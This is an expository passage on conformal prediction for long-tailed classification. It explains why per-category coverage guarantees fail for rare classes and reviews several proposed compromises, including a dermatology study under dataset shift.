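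Even with a guarantee for each category, a set with a single rare label can also be unreliable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 compounds are toxic, and the sets contain the true category for 90% of toxic and 90% of harmless compounds. The other 990 harmless compounds could all get the set "toxic", along with 90 toxic ones. Both guarantees would hold, but the answer "toxic" would be right only about 8% of the time. The guarantee covers how often a toxic compound has "toxic" in its set, but someone reading the set wants to know how often that label is right, which only checks of the answers themselves can show.

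### Guarantees with very few examples

For a 90% guarantee with eight held-out examples of a category, the rule for the limit gives 0.1 × 9, which rounds down to zero. There is then no limit, and the category has to go into every set. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least nine held-out examples of each category, and a 95% guarantee needs 19. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) report in *Predicted Class Correction* that the median species has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, and two in iNaturalist 2018. With a separate 90% guarantee for each species, every set would contain more than 500 species in the first collection and more than 4,000 in the second.

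*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes two compromises, one of which divides each category's probability by its share of the training data before applying a single limit. A probability of 2% for a species with 0.1% of the data then counts as 20, while 90% for a species with half of the data counts as 1.8. If the probabilities and shares are exact, this gives the highest coverage, averaged equally over categories, for a given average set size. The method keeps the overall coverage guarantee but gives none for any particular species.

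Their other compromise takes a weighted average of the shared limit and the category's own limit. If the shared limit is 0.15 and a species has too few examples to set its own, its own limit counts as 0, and the average with equal weights is 0.075. The species' label then appears in more sets than under the shared limit, but not in all of them. In theory the overall guarantee drops from 90% to 80%, but Ding and colleagues found coverage close to 90% in practice.

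*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees coverage averaged over categories, and extends the guarantee to groups of categories with any chosen weights. This suits frequency bands, since a band of rare species could count as much as a band of common ones even if no single species has nine examples. But good coverage of the other species in a band can still mask one that is badly covered. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) keeps the ordinary guarantee of overall coverage and adjusts the scores to narrow the gap in coverage between common and rare categories.

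Frequency may be the wrong basis for deciding which categories need protection. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) calibrated prediction sets for seven skin conditions on one image collection and tested them on another. With one of their four models, an existing method covered 96.4% of all cases but only 77.0% of those with actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. The worst-covered condition changed with the model and wasn't always a rare one. Akhtar and Tanveer therefore loosened the limits for conditions that had poor coverage on validation data or too few examples to tell. This raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%, but the method sent 20% of the images to a doctor without an answer. The sets for the rest contained 6.3 of the seven conditions on average, so a doctor would learn very little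 from them. Coverage also isn't guaranteed on the new collection, because its images don't come from the same source as the calibration data.

For categories without held-out examples, Octadion and colleagues estimate the limit from the classifier's weights, which show how closely a category resembles its neighbours. They tested this on 300 ImageNet categories after deleting all their calibration examples. Coverage of the worst category improved by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11), while the average set size stayed the same. However, these categories still had plenty of training images, unlike truly rare ones, and the method brought no improvement on iNaturalist 2018. They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per category, they couldn't have shown an improvement in the worst category even with limits computed from the test labels.
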